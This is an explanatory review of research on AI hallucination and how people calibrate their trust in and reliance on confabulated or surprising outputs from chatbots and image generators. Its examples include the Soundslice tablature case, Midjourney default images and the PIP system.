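# How People Interpret and Rely on Confabulated or Unexpected AI Outputs

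## What confabulated outputs are and how trust in them is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but they sometimes cite court cases that don't exist or give a person the wrong birthday, in the same tone they use for accurate statements. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a confabulated output, or confabulation, though most studies call it a hallucination. Confabulations are one kind of unexpected output, a term for anything a model produces that the user did not anticipate, including answers that are correct and new.

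Some people take such output as fact, some treat it as a lucky find, and some give up on the system. Researchers can measure whether these reactions match the system's actual reliability, using tools that come partly from weather forecasting and partly from studies of pilots and factory operators.

### Why a model can write a fluent falsehood

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it answers a question by adding likely words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that this is predicting plausible continuations, not retrieving verified facts. The likely answer is usually true when the training text repeats that truth often, but when the text contains little about a subject, the model still gives whichever answer is likeliest, just as fluently.

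In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements would have to separate the two at least implicitly, so writing is in a sense the harder job. The proof makes this exact. It turns a language model into a sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and then tests that sorter on an even mix of true statements and random errors. The result is a floor under the model's error rate:

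error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. For birthdays it is tiny, because each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and the authors argue that it is small after the first stage of training. When both terms are small, the model writes falsehoods at least roughly twice as often as it mis-sorts them. Birthdays are hard to get right because no pattern connects a person with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions, even when the training text contains no errors.

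The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes one-off details, where errors are unavoidable at this stage, from recurring regularities such as grammar, where errors are avoidable. This also explains why confabulations read so well. The training text contains many examples of how a citation or a date should look, but perhaps only one example of the specific citation or date the user wants.

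Sources disagree on whether developers can eliminate hallucinations. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports a set of theorems by which any computable model must hallucinate on some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai work, calls hallucinations avoidable because a model can abstain (decline to answer, or say "I don't know") when uncertain. The disagreement is mostly about how to score "I don't know". The theorems assume that every question has a single correct output and count any other output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would normally count as one too. OpenAI treats it as a way of avoiding the error. OpenAI's standard seems more useful for users, since a model that abstains when unsure wastes some of their time but leaves them with no false belief. Models abstain less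 than they could, partly because the usual tests reward guessing over abstaining.

### False, off the request, or right and surprising

Confabulation is only one kind of AI output that can surprise a user. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates factuality errors, where the answer contradicts the real world, from faithfulness errors, where the answer does not fit the user's instructions or the material supplied. If someone asks for a two-line summary and gets a page, that is a faithfulness error, even if every sentence on the page is true. It is also a faithfulness error when an artist asks an image generator for a horse and gets one with five legs, though the artist may prefer that image.

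The remaining possibility is a correct answer that the user did not expect. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will find "Canberra" surprising. Taxonomies of model error exclude such answers because they are not errors, but they matter a great deal for how people react, because a correct surprise and a false one can feel identical when first read. Telling them apart requires verification, which means checking the answer against a source or test other than the model's own output. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) notes that some scholars see creative value in unpredictable output, but argues that this creativity remains unintended and uncontrolled without an understanding of how such output arises.

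Researchers disagree about what to call false outputs. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, while a confabulation is a false memory that fills a gap, which the patient usually believes and tells without meaning to deceive. A chatbot perceives nothing, so "confabulation" better describes its invented facts and references, as de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026). They find "hallucination" more apt for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or noise. They limit the comparison with psychiatric symptoms to outward behaviour, because a language model has no episodic memory and no awareness of being right or wrong. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also prefers "confabulation", because "hallucination" places the error in perception.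 Some writers use "confabulation" more narrowly. For de Boer and colleagues, a model that repeats a mistake from its training text is misinformed rather than confabulating. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, keep the term for answers that are arbitrary as well as incorrect, which would fit the three birthdays. A user looking at a single false answer can seldom tell which of these processes produced it, so it is reasonable to use the word for all of them when the subject is the user.

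### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers measure trust, a user's attitude that a system can be depended on, by asking users about it, and they measure reliance, which is acting on a system's output, by observing what users do. The standard account of how the two relate is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which reviewed research on autopilots, process control and similar automation. Its examples include people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

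Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so reliance can depend on more than trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may have doubts about it but still judge that following it is the best choice available.

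Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which they expect to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of those capabilities distrust, which they expect to lead to disuse. When a system gives answers, the corresponding behaviours are overreliance (following wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output).

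Their model requires resolution and specificity as well as an overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is low if a system goes from poor to excellent and the user's trust barely changes. Specificity is whether the user trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A user with high specificity might trust a chatbot to correct grammar but doubt its legal citations, and doubt them more once the conversation turns to an obscure court.

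People's reported attitudes towards automated systems don't always match their behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite an earlier study of automation in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards machines unexpectedly caught more of the failures of a system with constant reliability than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%). A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing how people respond to wrong answers.

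### One hundred answers, three readers

A hypothetical example shows what the measures detect. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about history and gets 70 right. Ana, Ben and Clara each answer every question alone first, then see the model's answer, say how likely it is to be right, and give a final answer. Each of them gets 60 right alone. In each case, the person and the model are both right on 46 questions and both wrong on 16. Only the model is right on another 24, and only the person is right on the remaining 14.

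Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates it with a weather forecast: if the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

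expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

An error of zero is perfect. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each state their confidence in 100 of a model's answers, 70 of which are right. Ana says 70% for every answer, so she has a single group and her error is zero. Ben says 90% for half of the answers and 50% for the other half, but he assigns the levels arbitrarily, and each half contains 35 right answers. His average confidence is also 70%, but he is 20 points too high in one group and 20 points too low in the other, so his error is 0.20. Clara uses the same two levels as Ben, but 45 of the 50 answers she rates at 90% are right, as are 25 of the 50 she rates at 50%, so her error is zero.

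By this measure Ana and Clara are equally good, but Ana has no idea which 30 answers are false. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ana scores 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Ben also scores 0.5 because his halves are random. Clara has 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer received more confidence in 1,125 of them and tied in 850, so her AUC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.74.

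AUC has a limitation too, because it depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. If Clara had said 100% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%, her AUC would still be 0.74, but her calibration error would rise from zero to 0.20. Researchers can compute both measures for the confidence a model expresses and for the confidence a reader forms, and the results may differ between model and reader.

The difference matters when the readers have time to verify only 50 answers. Clara checks the ones she rated at 50% and finds 25 of the 30 falsehoods. Ana has to choose at random and can expect to find 15.

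### From confidence to action

Confidence is self-reported. To measure behavior, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both require the reader's first and final answers.

Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the system agree from the start, because if both say yes and the final answer is yes, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

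Suppose each reader takes the model's answer when more than 50% confident in it, and otherwise keeps the first answer.

| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Relative AI reliance | 24/24 = 1.00 | 12/24 = 0.50 | 15/24 = 0.63 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0/14 = 0 | 7/14 = 0.50 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
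| Final answers correct | 70 | 65 | 73 |

Ana correctly believes that the model is right 70% of the time, so she always follows it and gives up all 14 of her right answers that differed from the model's. This is sensible given what she knows, because following the model everywhere earns her 70 points, compared with 60 on her own. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is well calibrated but has no specificity. Only Clara beats both the model and her own unaided score, which is Schemmer and colleagues' condition for appropriate reliance.

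The two ratios are best read together. A person who switches in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of whether the advice is good, has ratios that add up to 1, as Ana's and Ben's do. Only a sum above 1, such as Clara's (about 1.48), is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

The first real data on these ratios came from Schemmer and colleagues, who had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. They chose the reviews so that the advice was right half of the time, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%, so participants switched to right advice in about 30% of cases and to wrong advice in about 28%. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure to mean that people were quite able to recognise wrong advice, but rates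 this close suggest that people mostly kept their first answer either way. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, switching to right advice rose to 38.87% and switching to wrong advice only to about 31%, so participants did distinguish somewhat between the two, though the rise in switching to right advice was of borderline statistical significance. Trust scores on a seven-point questionnaire scale did not reflect this change in behaviour, averaging 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

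Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but according to the paper, this should not be read as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

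Studies do not always count the same events as "overreliance", so their figures need to be compared with care. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used an older convention that counts any wrong final answer given after wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the person was already wrong before the advice. Ana overrelies 30 times by the older count and 14 times by the newer one. Twenty of the 22 experiments drew on novices, often crowd workers with little at stake, and people who know a subject well may catch more false answers than these figures suggest.

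## Artists and odd generated images

An artist who keeps a generated picture of a five-legged horse has not come to believe anything false, because most such pictures are not meant as factual claims. The artist may still mistake a stock image for an original one, or enjoy the surprise and end up with weaker work.

### Glitches as artistic material

Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. In *The Prompt Artists*, Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) studied some early enthusiasts at a US technology company that had built its own generators. They collected 161 survey responses and interviewed 11 heavy users, each of whom had made thousands of images. Curiosity was the most common reason for using the generators (79%), ahead of making art (49%). Most respondents (63%) wanted more control over the output.

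Many of the artists tried to avoid glitches. Dan Smith, who makes pictures of hybrid animals, often added "tall grass" to his prompts because the generators drew paws badly and grass hid them. Paul Emmerich looked for glitches instead. Emmerich once prompted a generator for a cross between a clock and a snail on an infinite mirror, and the reflections came out wrong. Emmerich called the result "technically a failure but still amazing" and explored bad reflections in further pieces. Emmerich also noticed that the generator tended to put a cat's face on a cat's back, and made that into a style too.

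Both artists knew their glitch well enough to predict it. The first faulty mirror was a surprise, but a fault has to recur before an artist can build a style on it, and by then the artist expects it. Emmerich is also the only interviewee whom Chang and colleagues describe as looking for imperfections, so while the study is good evidence that an artist can work this way, it provides no evidence that many do.

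Artists used accidents long before image generators existed. *Latent-surrealism* (Horvath, 2026) cites Dada, the anti-rational art movement that began in Zürich in 1916, as the precedent. The Dadaist Tristan Tzara gave instructions for writing a poem by cutting a newspaper into words, shaking them in a bag and copying them out in the order they emerged. Horvath argues that the absurd results of image generators continue this tradition, and that when anyone can easily make a polished picture, its value lies more in the idea than in the craft. One of Horvath's examples is *Deep House* (2022) by the architect Matias del Campo, who trained a generator on more than 2,000 house plans. The layouts it produced look familiar at first and then strange, and del Campo uses the strangeness as a design method.

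The comparison with Tzara is imperfect because a generator's accidents favour whatever is most common in its training data, while every scrap of newspaper in Tzara's bag had the same chance of being drawn. Horvath also describes the designer Hassan Ragab, who combined ancient Egyptian architecture with abstract expressionism in his prompts and got impossible heaps of stone. Ragab found that when he asked for Pharaonic or Islamic buildings, the results drifted towards Western ones, because Western images dominate the training data.

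### The UnReality Camera

People who are not looking for glitches have more mixed reactions to them. *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (Yin, Chiang and Xiao, 2026) presents the UnReality Camera, a handheld device the researchers built that resembles a Polaroid but prints an altered version of the scene. The user points it at something, says how the scene should change, picks one of four styles (anime, whimsical, fantastical or realistic) and presses a button. Software transcribes the speech, a language model turns the transcript into keywords, and Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to fit them. The picture comes out of a small printer about a minute after the button press.

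The user's intent can get lost at several of these steps. For instance, when someone said "Imagine this place a hundred years from now", the language model passed on "futuristic city, overgrown vegetation, advanced technology", and it had added the overgrown vegetation itself.

Fifteen people aged 18 to 48 tried the camera. Each spent about 50 minutes walking in and around a university building with a researcher, photographing whatever they liked, and then discussed the results in an interview. They took seven to ten pictures each.

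Participants' reactions depended largely on whether they already had an image in mind. One man, who at one point asked for a porcupine, found it "jarring" when the camera changed the whole background, and said the results were rarely better than what he had imagined. A woman who had said only "I am hungry" had no particular picture in mind, and called such cases "more fun and serendipitous". Another participant photographed a staircase with the words "I'm tired, heading home", and later interpreted the printed picture as a subway train home. The same participant found it "a bit off-putting" when a picture was completely different from what he wanted, which suggests that reactions depended on a person's aim at the time as well as on temperament.

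Yin and colleagues suspect that the spoken prompt made the disappointments worse, because people who can say what they want expect to get it. They recommend telling users in advance that such a camera produces imagined possibilities, not precise edits. Some participants enjoyed the suspense of waiting for the print, though one pointed out that by the time a failed picture arrives, the moment has passed.

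Expectations plausibly affect how much people enjoy a picture, but this study can't show that they do. Participants chose their own prompts, and they described their expectations while using the camera or afterwards, so people who liked a picture may have remembered expecting less than they did. Vague prompts are also easier to satisfy. Almost any picture of food fits "I am hungry", but someone who asks for a porcupine will notice if it's missing. A better test would show the same picture to people with and without a goal.

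### Default images in Midjourney

An image that someone enjoys as a surprise may be less original than it looks. Image generators return a picture even when they recognise nothing in the prompt, much as a language model may make up a person's birthday. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) found that Midjourney often responds to such prompts with "default images", which closely resemble one another even though the prompts are unrelated.

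To provoke them, the team wrote 130 prompts of six kinds:

- rare or invented names, such as "Kirk Kirkson"
- corrupted words, such as "tractoajrte"
- web addresses
- words from languages that are scarce in training data, such as the Finnish "hevonen" (horse)
- glitch tokens, which are strings known to make language models misbehave
- syllables and abbreviations, such as "BCD"

Midjourney made four pictures for each prompt, and the team found ten default images among the 520 results. One of them, which they named Lady-Birdhead, is a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

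In further trials, adding a style such as cubism changed the look of the picture but not the motif. Putting the unknown word into a longer prompt usually removed the motif, because Midjourney drew the words it recognised. Changing the seed, a number that sets the random starting point, produced different default images from the same prompt.

The seed affects how often ordinary users see the same image. Simonen and colleagues fixed it in their main trial, but most users get a random one. When the team searched 757,728 images from Midjourney's public channels, they found none of their original ten but identified 4,715 other groups of similar images with dissimilar prompts, which made up just under 5% of the collection. The collection included only prompts of up to 25 characters, and the total depends on the team's similarity thresholds, so the figure is not an estimate of how common default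 images are on Midjourney.

Default images are most likely when a prompt is unusual, so people who are trying to be original get most of them. A user who types an invented word and gets the default image Lady-Birdhead sees a striking picture, but can't tell from it that other invented words produce nearly the same one. One artist Chang and colleagues interviewed was proudest of a random string of characters that gave beautiful results. That string may also have triggered a default image, although the generator was different. Another artist in the study ran image searches on successful pictures to check that they were new. This is a sensible check, but it finds only pictures that someone has put online.

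The problem may extend beyond unknown words. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Sun, 2025) reports that generators also fall back on familiar solutions in design tasks, which makes their output less novel and varied. Users may not notice this. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), participants' confidence often didn't match their understanding of the tools. Some thought of a generator as an advanced search engine, and such beliefs shaped how they explained unexpected pictures and what they tried next.

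To find out how default images affect satisfaction, Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people online four pictures with their prompts and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 7. For two of the pictures, the team had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the image. For example, participants read a request for a woman with a raven on her head, but Midjourney had received "Greagoft" in place of "raven".

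| Picture | Mean satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Matches the prompt | 4.6 |
| Subtle mismatch ("raven" replaced) | 4.9 |
| Noticeable mismatch ("leaves and flowers" replaced) | 2.6 |
| Default image from a prompt unknown to Midjourney | 2.4 |

People disliked the default image and the noticeable mismatch, but the subtle mismatch did not lower satisfaction. With only one picture of each kind, the ratings may partly reflect how attractive the pictures were. The participants also had not written the prompts. They read a description and judged a picture against it, so they all had a goal, and their dissatisfaction fits what Yin and colleagues heard from people who had an image in mind. It is not known how they would have rated the default image without a prompt beside it.

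### Measuring departure from the prompt

Some researchers regard straying from the prompt as a creative ability in itself. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug! Measuring Fluidity in Image Generators* (Ramaswamy, Navaratnarajah and Chockler, 2024) cites interviews in which artists described glitches as signs of creativity, and proposes a way to measure this ability, which it calls fluidity. It defines fluidity as how far a generator's output departs from the meaning of its prompt, on a scale from completely random to completely faithful.

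Their method works like the party game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. A captioning program describes a photograph, an image generator draws a picture from the caption, and the program captions the new picture. This repeats for up to 15 pictures. Other software compares each new picture and caption with the originals. The chain "breaks" when the captions no longer mean similar things, when the objects in the pictures no longer correspond, or when an overall similarity score falls too low. One chain began with the caption "A sign advertising a toilet for sale". The sign later showed a man and a woman, and the chain broke when the couple began holding hands. By the fifteenth picture, the caption described a woman with red nails and a yellow shirt.

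Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs through each of 12 pairings of a generator with a captioning program. For each pairing, they recorded how many chains broke at each length and compared that distribution with an even spread, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

score = sum over chain lengths of p × log(p ÷ u)

Here p is the share of chains with a given length, and u is what that share would be if all lengths were equally common. A score of zero means the lengths are evenly spread, which the team takes as the mark of a random generator, and higher scores are supposed to mean greater faithfulness. The 12 pairings scored between 0.38 and 0.95. To imitate a faithful generator, the team also assembled control chains from real photographs of a single kind of animal, and these scored about 2.1 to 2.2.

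The scale can rate an unfaithful generator as highly faithful. A generator that ignored its prompts would break nearly every chain at the first picture, and it would score well because its chain lengths would be so unevenly spread. The published figures show a mild version of this problem. With the captioning program TextCaps, Stable Diffusion's chains lasted 4.4 pictures on average and another generator, OpenDalle, averaged 5.3, yet Stable Diffusion gets the more faithful score (0.46 against 0.38). Average chain length would be a simpler guide, but it would still depend on the captioning program and the chosen thresholds. The team's tests also found no significant difference between any two of the four generators.

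A better formula would still measure departure from the prompt. It would not measure quality, because nobody rated the pictures, and it would not measure surprise. *Estimating Image Creativity* (2026) defines surprise by how unexpected or implausible an image feels to a viewer, with a frog playing a guitar near the top of the scale and a plate and spoon on a table near the bottom. If a user asks for the frog and the generator draws it, the image matches the prompt and still surprises people. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' chains, two parked trucks were gradually replaced by a road lined with trees, a large departure that would surprise hardly anyone.

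### Whether surprise improves the work

*FocusGen* (2026) makes a reasonable case for tools that surprise designers. It argues that existing tools help designers explore options they know about but cannot show them perspectives they haven't thought to look for. Testing whether unexpected images do this requires assessing the finished work, but most of the evidence so far is about how people felt. Chang and colleagues interviewed people about their pictures, as did Yin and colleagues, and Simonen and colleagues asked for satisfaction ratings. None of them had independent judges assess what people made.

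Experiments that did assess the work are less encouraging. Several concern design fixation, the tendency to stick to a limited set of ideas. In the best known, *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants designed a chatbot avatar. According to the summary in *Inkspire* (2025), people with an image generator showed more fixation than people who used image search or had no help, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) contrasts an experimental finding of this kind with another study, whose participants rated generated images as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than image search. How inspired people say they feel is therefore a poor guide to how original their ideas are.

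The avatar experiment compared generated images with other sources of ideas, not surprising images with predictable ones, so it does not show that surprise is harmful. One possible explanation for its result is that the pictures looked too finished. Earlier design research found more fixation with polished images than with rough sketches, so some newer tools produce rougher pictures.

*Expandora* (2025) comes closer to testing unpredictability. It describes a tool that suggests varied prompts, which eight people compared with a simpler system. They rated the tool's ideas as less predictable (1.75 against 3.88 on an agreement scale), and their prompts were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.48 against 0.67. But the tool scored no better on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work. Seven of the eight preferred it for exploring diverse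 ideas, but only five preferred it for creative exploration overall, because it helped them branch out but not narrow down their ideas. These results are evidence that a tool can widen a search, but they don't show that the final designs were better.

Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, measured both the feelings and the finished work of nine design students, who invented mascots for apps in three 20-minute sessions. The students gave an image generator a written prompt in one session, a sketch in another, and a sketch with a few descriptive tags in the third. Whenever the input included a sketch, the generator also received a hidden instruction to keep the picture rough and add new details. It turned one student's snail into a two-legged creature, part tortoise and part bird, with a horn for a shell. The students then drew their own ideas on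 paper, and two experts assessed the 177 drawings without knowing which session each came from.

The students enjoyed the sketch version less than the text version, and the researchers estimated a 99% probability that the difference was real. Some thought the unexpected pictures were "technical glitches", since nobody had told them that the roughness was deliberate. With the sketch version, their drawings were not clearly better or worse in variety, originality or quality. They made more drawings (68 against 55), but with nine students that difference could easily be chance.

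Adding tags brought enjoyment back to about the level of the text version, but the drawings became slightly less original, meaning that more students had similar ideas. The researchers estimate a 94% probability that the drop is real, and suggest that combining a sketch with tags constrained the generator's output too much. If they are right, designers benefit when the output departs somewhat from their input, even if they would rather it didn't. One student liked the tags for their consistency and for "extra ideas I didn't even think about", although originality was lowest in the version with tags.

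## Invented text as a source of ideas

In 2025 the music website Soundslice built a feature because ChatGPT had been telling people that it already existed. The false statement misled readers but gave the company a product idea. A sentence, unlike a picture of a five-legged horse, usually contains a claim, so its value as an idea depends on whether the reader knows the claim is false.

### Soundslice and the missing feature

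Soundslice's scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, reads the error logs to see which images scan badly. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) recounts how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began appearing in those logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a bare-bones guitar notation typed in ordinary keyboard characters, which the scanner had never supported. After weeks of puzzlement, Holovaty tried ChatGPT himself and found it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import tablature to hear it played. According to PC Gamer, he estimated that 5 to 10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two, or about 150 to 600 in total.

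The company considered covering its site with disclaimers, but instead built a tablature importer and mentioned it in the scanner's on-screen text. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the story, thought this was easier than getting OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making the claim. Holovaty was happy to add something useful, but felt that ChatGPT's claim had forced him to do it, and wondered whether a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

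The users believed ChatGPT's claim that Soundslice could play their tablature. For them it was simply bad advice, and the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the event as a case of ChatGPT reportedly misleading people. They could see that their upload had failed, but not whether ChatGPT or Soundslice was at fault, and Holovaty complained that the false claim made his company look bad. He knew what his own software could do, so he was never at risk of believing the claim. He could treat it as a suggestion and judge it by the people who kept trying to use the feature.

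The uploads are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because ChatGPT had sent the users to Soundslice. Holovaty had put a tablature importer near the bottom of the software he expected to write that year, and his post gives no figures on how many people used it afterwards. ChatGPT's false claim was also unusual because Soundslice could make it true by adding a feature, which isn't possible for a false claim such as Adam Kalai's birthday being 3 July.

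Some programmers use this kind of error deliberately. In an online discussion of Holovaty's post, a user called kragen described asking the language model GPT-4 to guess the design of a programming interface (the set of commands that other programs use to control a piece of software). When the guess was better than the existing design, kragen changed the interface to match it. Kragen also asked the model what a piece of code did, and took a wrong answer as a sign that the interface was confusing. Like Holovaty, kragen already knew the right answer, so the model's errors did no harm.

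### PIP, a system built to make things up

Most chatbot users don't know the right answer, but they can know that the system is making things up. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) describe a system that gives surreal answers to people who have agreed to receive them. The system is named after Pip, the character in *Moby-Dick* whose madness at sea seems to bring him insight. Pilcher and Tütüncü compare the system to stage magic, where the audience agrees to be fooled.

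They further trained a small version of Meta's language model Llama on 5,000 pairs of prompts and sample answers. One prompt asks a mythical creature what a supernova tastes like, and the sample answer includes "sweet with creation, fiery with destruction". The training method, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the model should keep its general language ability.

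People can type to PIP on a web page or talk to it through a mixed-reality headset, which shows digital objects in the user's real surroundings. In the headset version, software transcribes the question and PIP answers aloud. A second language model turns the answer into a description of an object, including its material and colour, and another program builds a 3D model of it. The model appears to float in the room, where the user can move it by hand.

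Pilcher and Tütüncü want designers to label invented text clearly, and suggest separate "imaginative" and "factual" modes. They also warn that getting people used to invented answers in one setting could undermine their trust in answers in other settings.

Much of what PIP produces is not confabulated output, because PIP does not present a supernova's flavour as a fact. It is closer to a fantasy writer than to a model that invents a birthday. A surreal answer that included a plausible date or a real person's name would be a harder case, because users could not tell from a label on the whole conversation which of those details were true.

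Ten early users tried PIP in storytelling and mixed-reality tasks. One said it was "like being nudged sideways, off-script in the best way", and others said that its odd suggestions made them reconsider or expand their ideas. The trial shows little more than that some people enjoyed PIP and felt inspired by it. It had no comparison group, so an ordinary chatbot asked for strange answers might have done as well. The paper reports no measure of creativity and no independent assessment of what the participants made, and the results from the design students who drew mascots show that enjoyment can rise while originality falls, or the reverse. The argument from consent depends on users being able to tell PIP's inventions from facts, but the paper does not report whether they could.

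### The argument that confabulation has creative value

The best-known defence of hallucinations came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in a conversation with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce in September 2023. In the edited transcript, Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he links much of the value of these systems to their hallucinations, because they can come up with new ideas. He said a developer could train a model never to say anything it was less than 100% sure of, but it would lose "the magic that people like so much". Benioff was more critical at the same event, saying "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies", according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023*.

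Altman was not telling people to believe what ChatGPT wrote. He had said earlier that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth" (Fortune, 2023). In the Salesforce conversation, he also said users want systems to be creative or factual on demand.

He claims that a model has to go beyond what is certain in order to be creative, which seems right, since nobody can be certain that a new idea will work. But his other claim, that false statements are part of the value, does not follow. A suggestion that Soundslice should import tablature would have provided the same idea as the false statement that it already did, without misleading anyone.

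Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, support Altman's view with examples from the history of science. They compare factual errors to Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, which people at first dismissed as a mistake. They also say answers that stray from the request resemble Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin.

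The comparisons to Copernicus and Fleming don't work well. Copernicus had reasons for his theory and his critics were wrong about it, whereas a confabulation is false or unsupported. Fleming's accident taught him something about the world because mould really was killing bacteria in his dish, but an invented sentence mostly reflects which words tend to go together. Both examples are also famous successes, and a fair count would include the dismissed ideas and laboratory accidents that came to nothing.

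The survey is more useful on how to evaluate invented text. It divides creative work into a divergent phase, which produces many ideas, and a convergent phase, which evaluates them. In the convergent phase, someone or something has to decide whether the task calls for invention, discard harmful output and pick out what is valuable. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing classifications of hallucinations offer little help with this, because they treat all hallucinations as defects.

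Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked for signs of value in the text itself. They argue that people often fill gaps in their knowledge with stories, which helps them make sense of things and communicate, and that confabulating models do something similar. To test this, they measured narrativity, or how much a text resembles a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. A text's narrativity score was the classifier's estimated probability that it is a story. They scored replies from three conversation datasets in which earlier researchers had separated hallucinated replies from truthful ones.

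| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored as more story-like in all three collections. But the two large gaps come from collections written wholly or partly by people, and the gap for ChatGPT's text is only 0.017, about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. In that collection, the score marking off the most story-like quarter was slightly higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759). Most of this evidence therefore concerns how people write when they go beyond their sources, and is only weak evidence about the language models people use now.

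Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent, according to another automatic score. The relationship was tiny (pseudo-R² of 0.004, where a value near zero means almost no explanatory power), but with 65,287 observations even a tiny relationship can be statistically significant.

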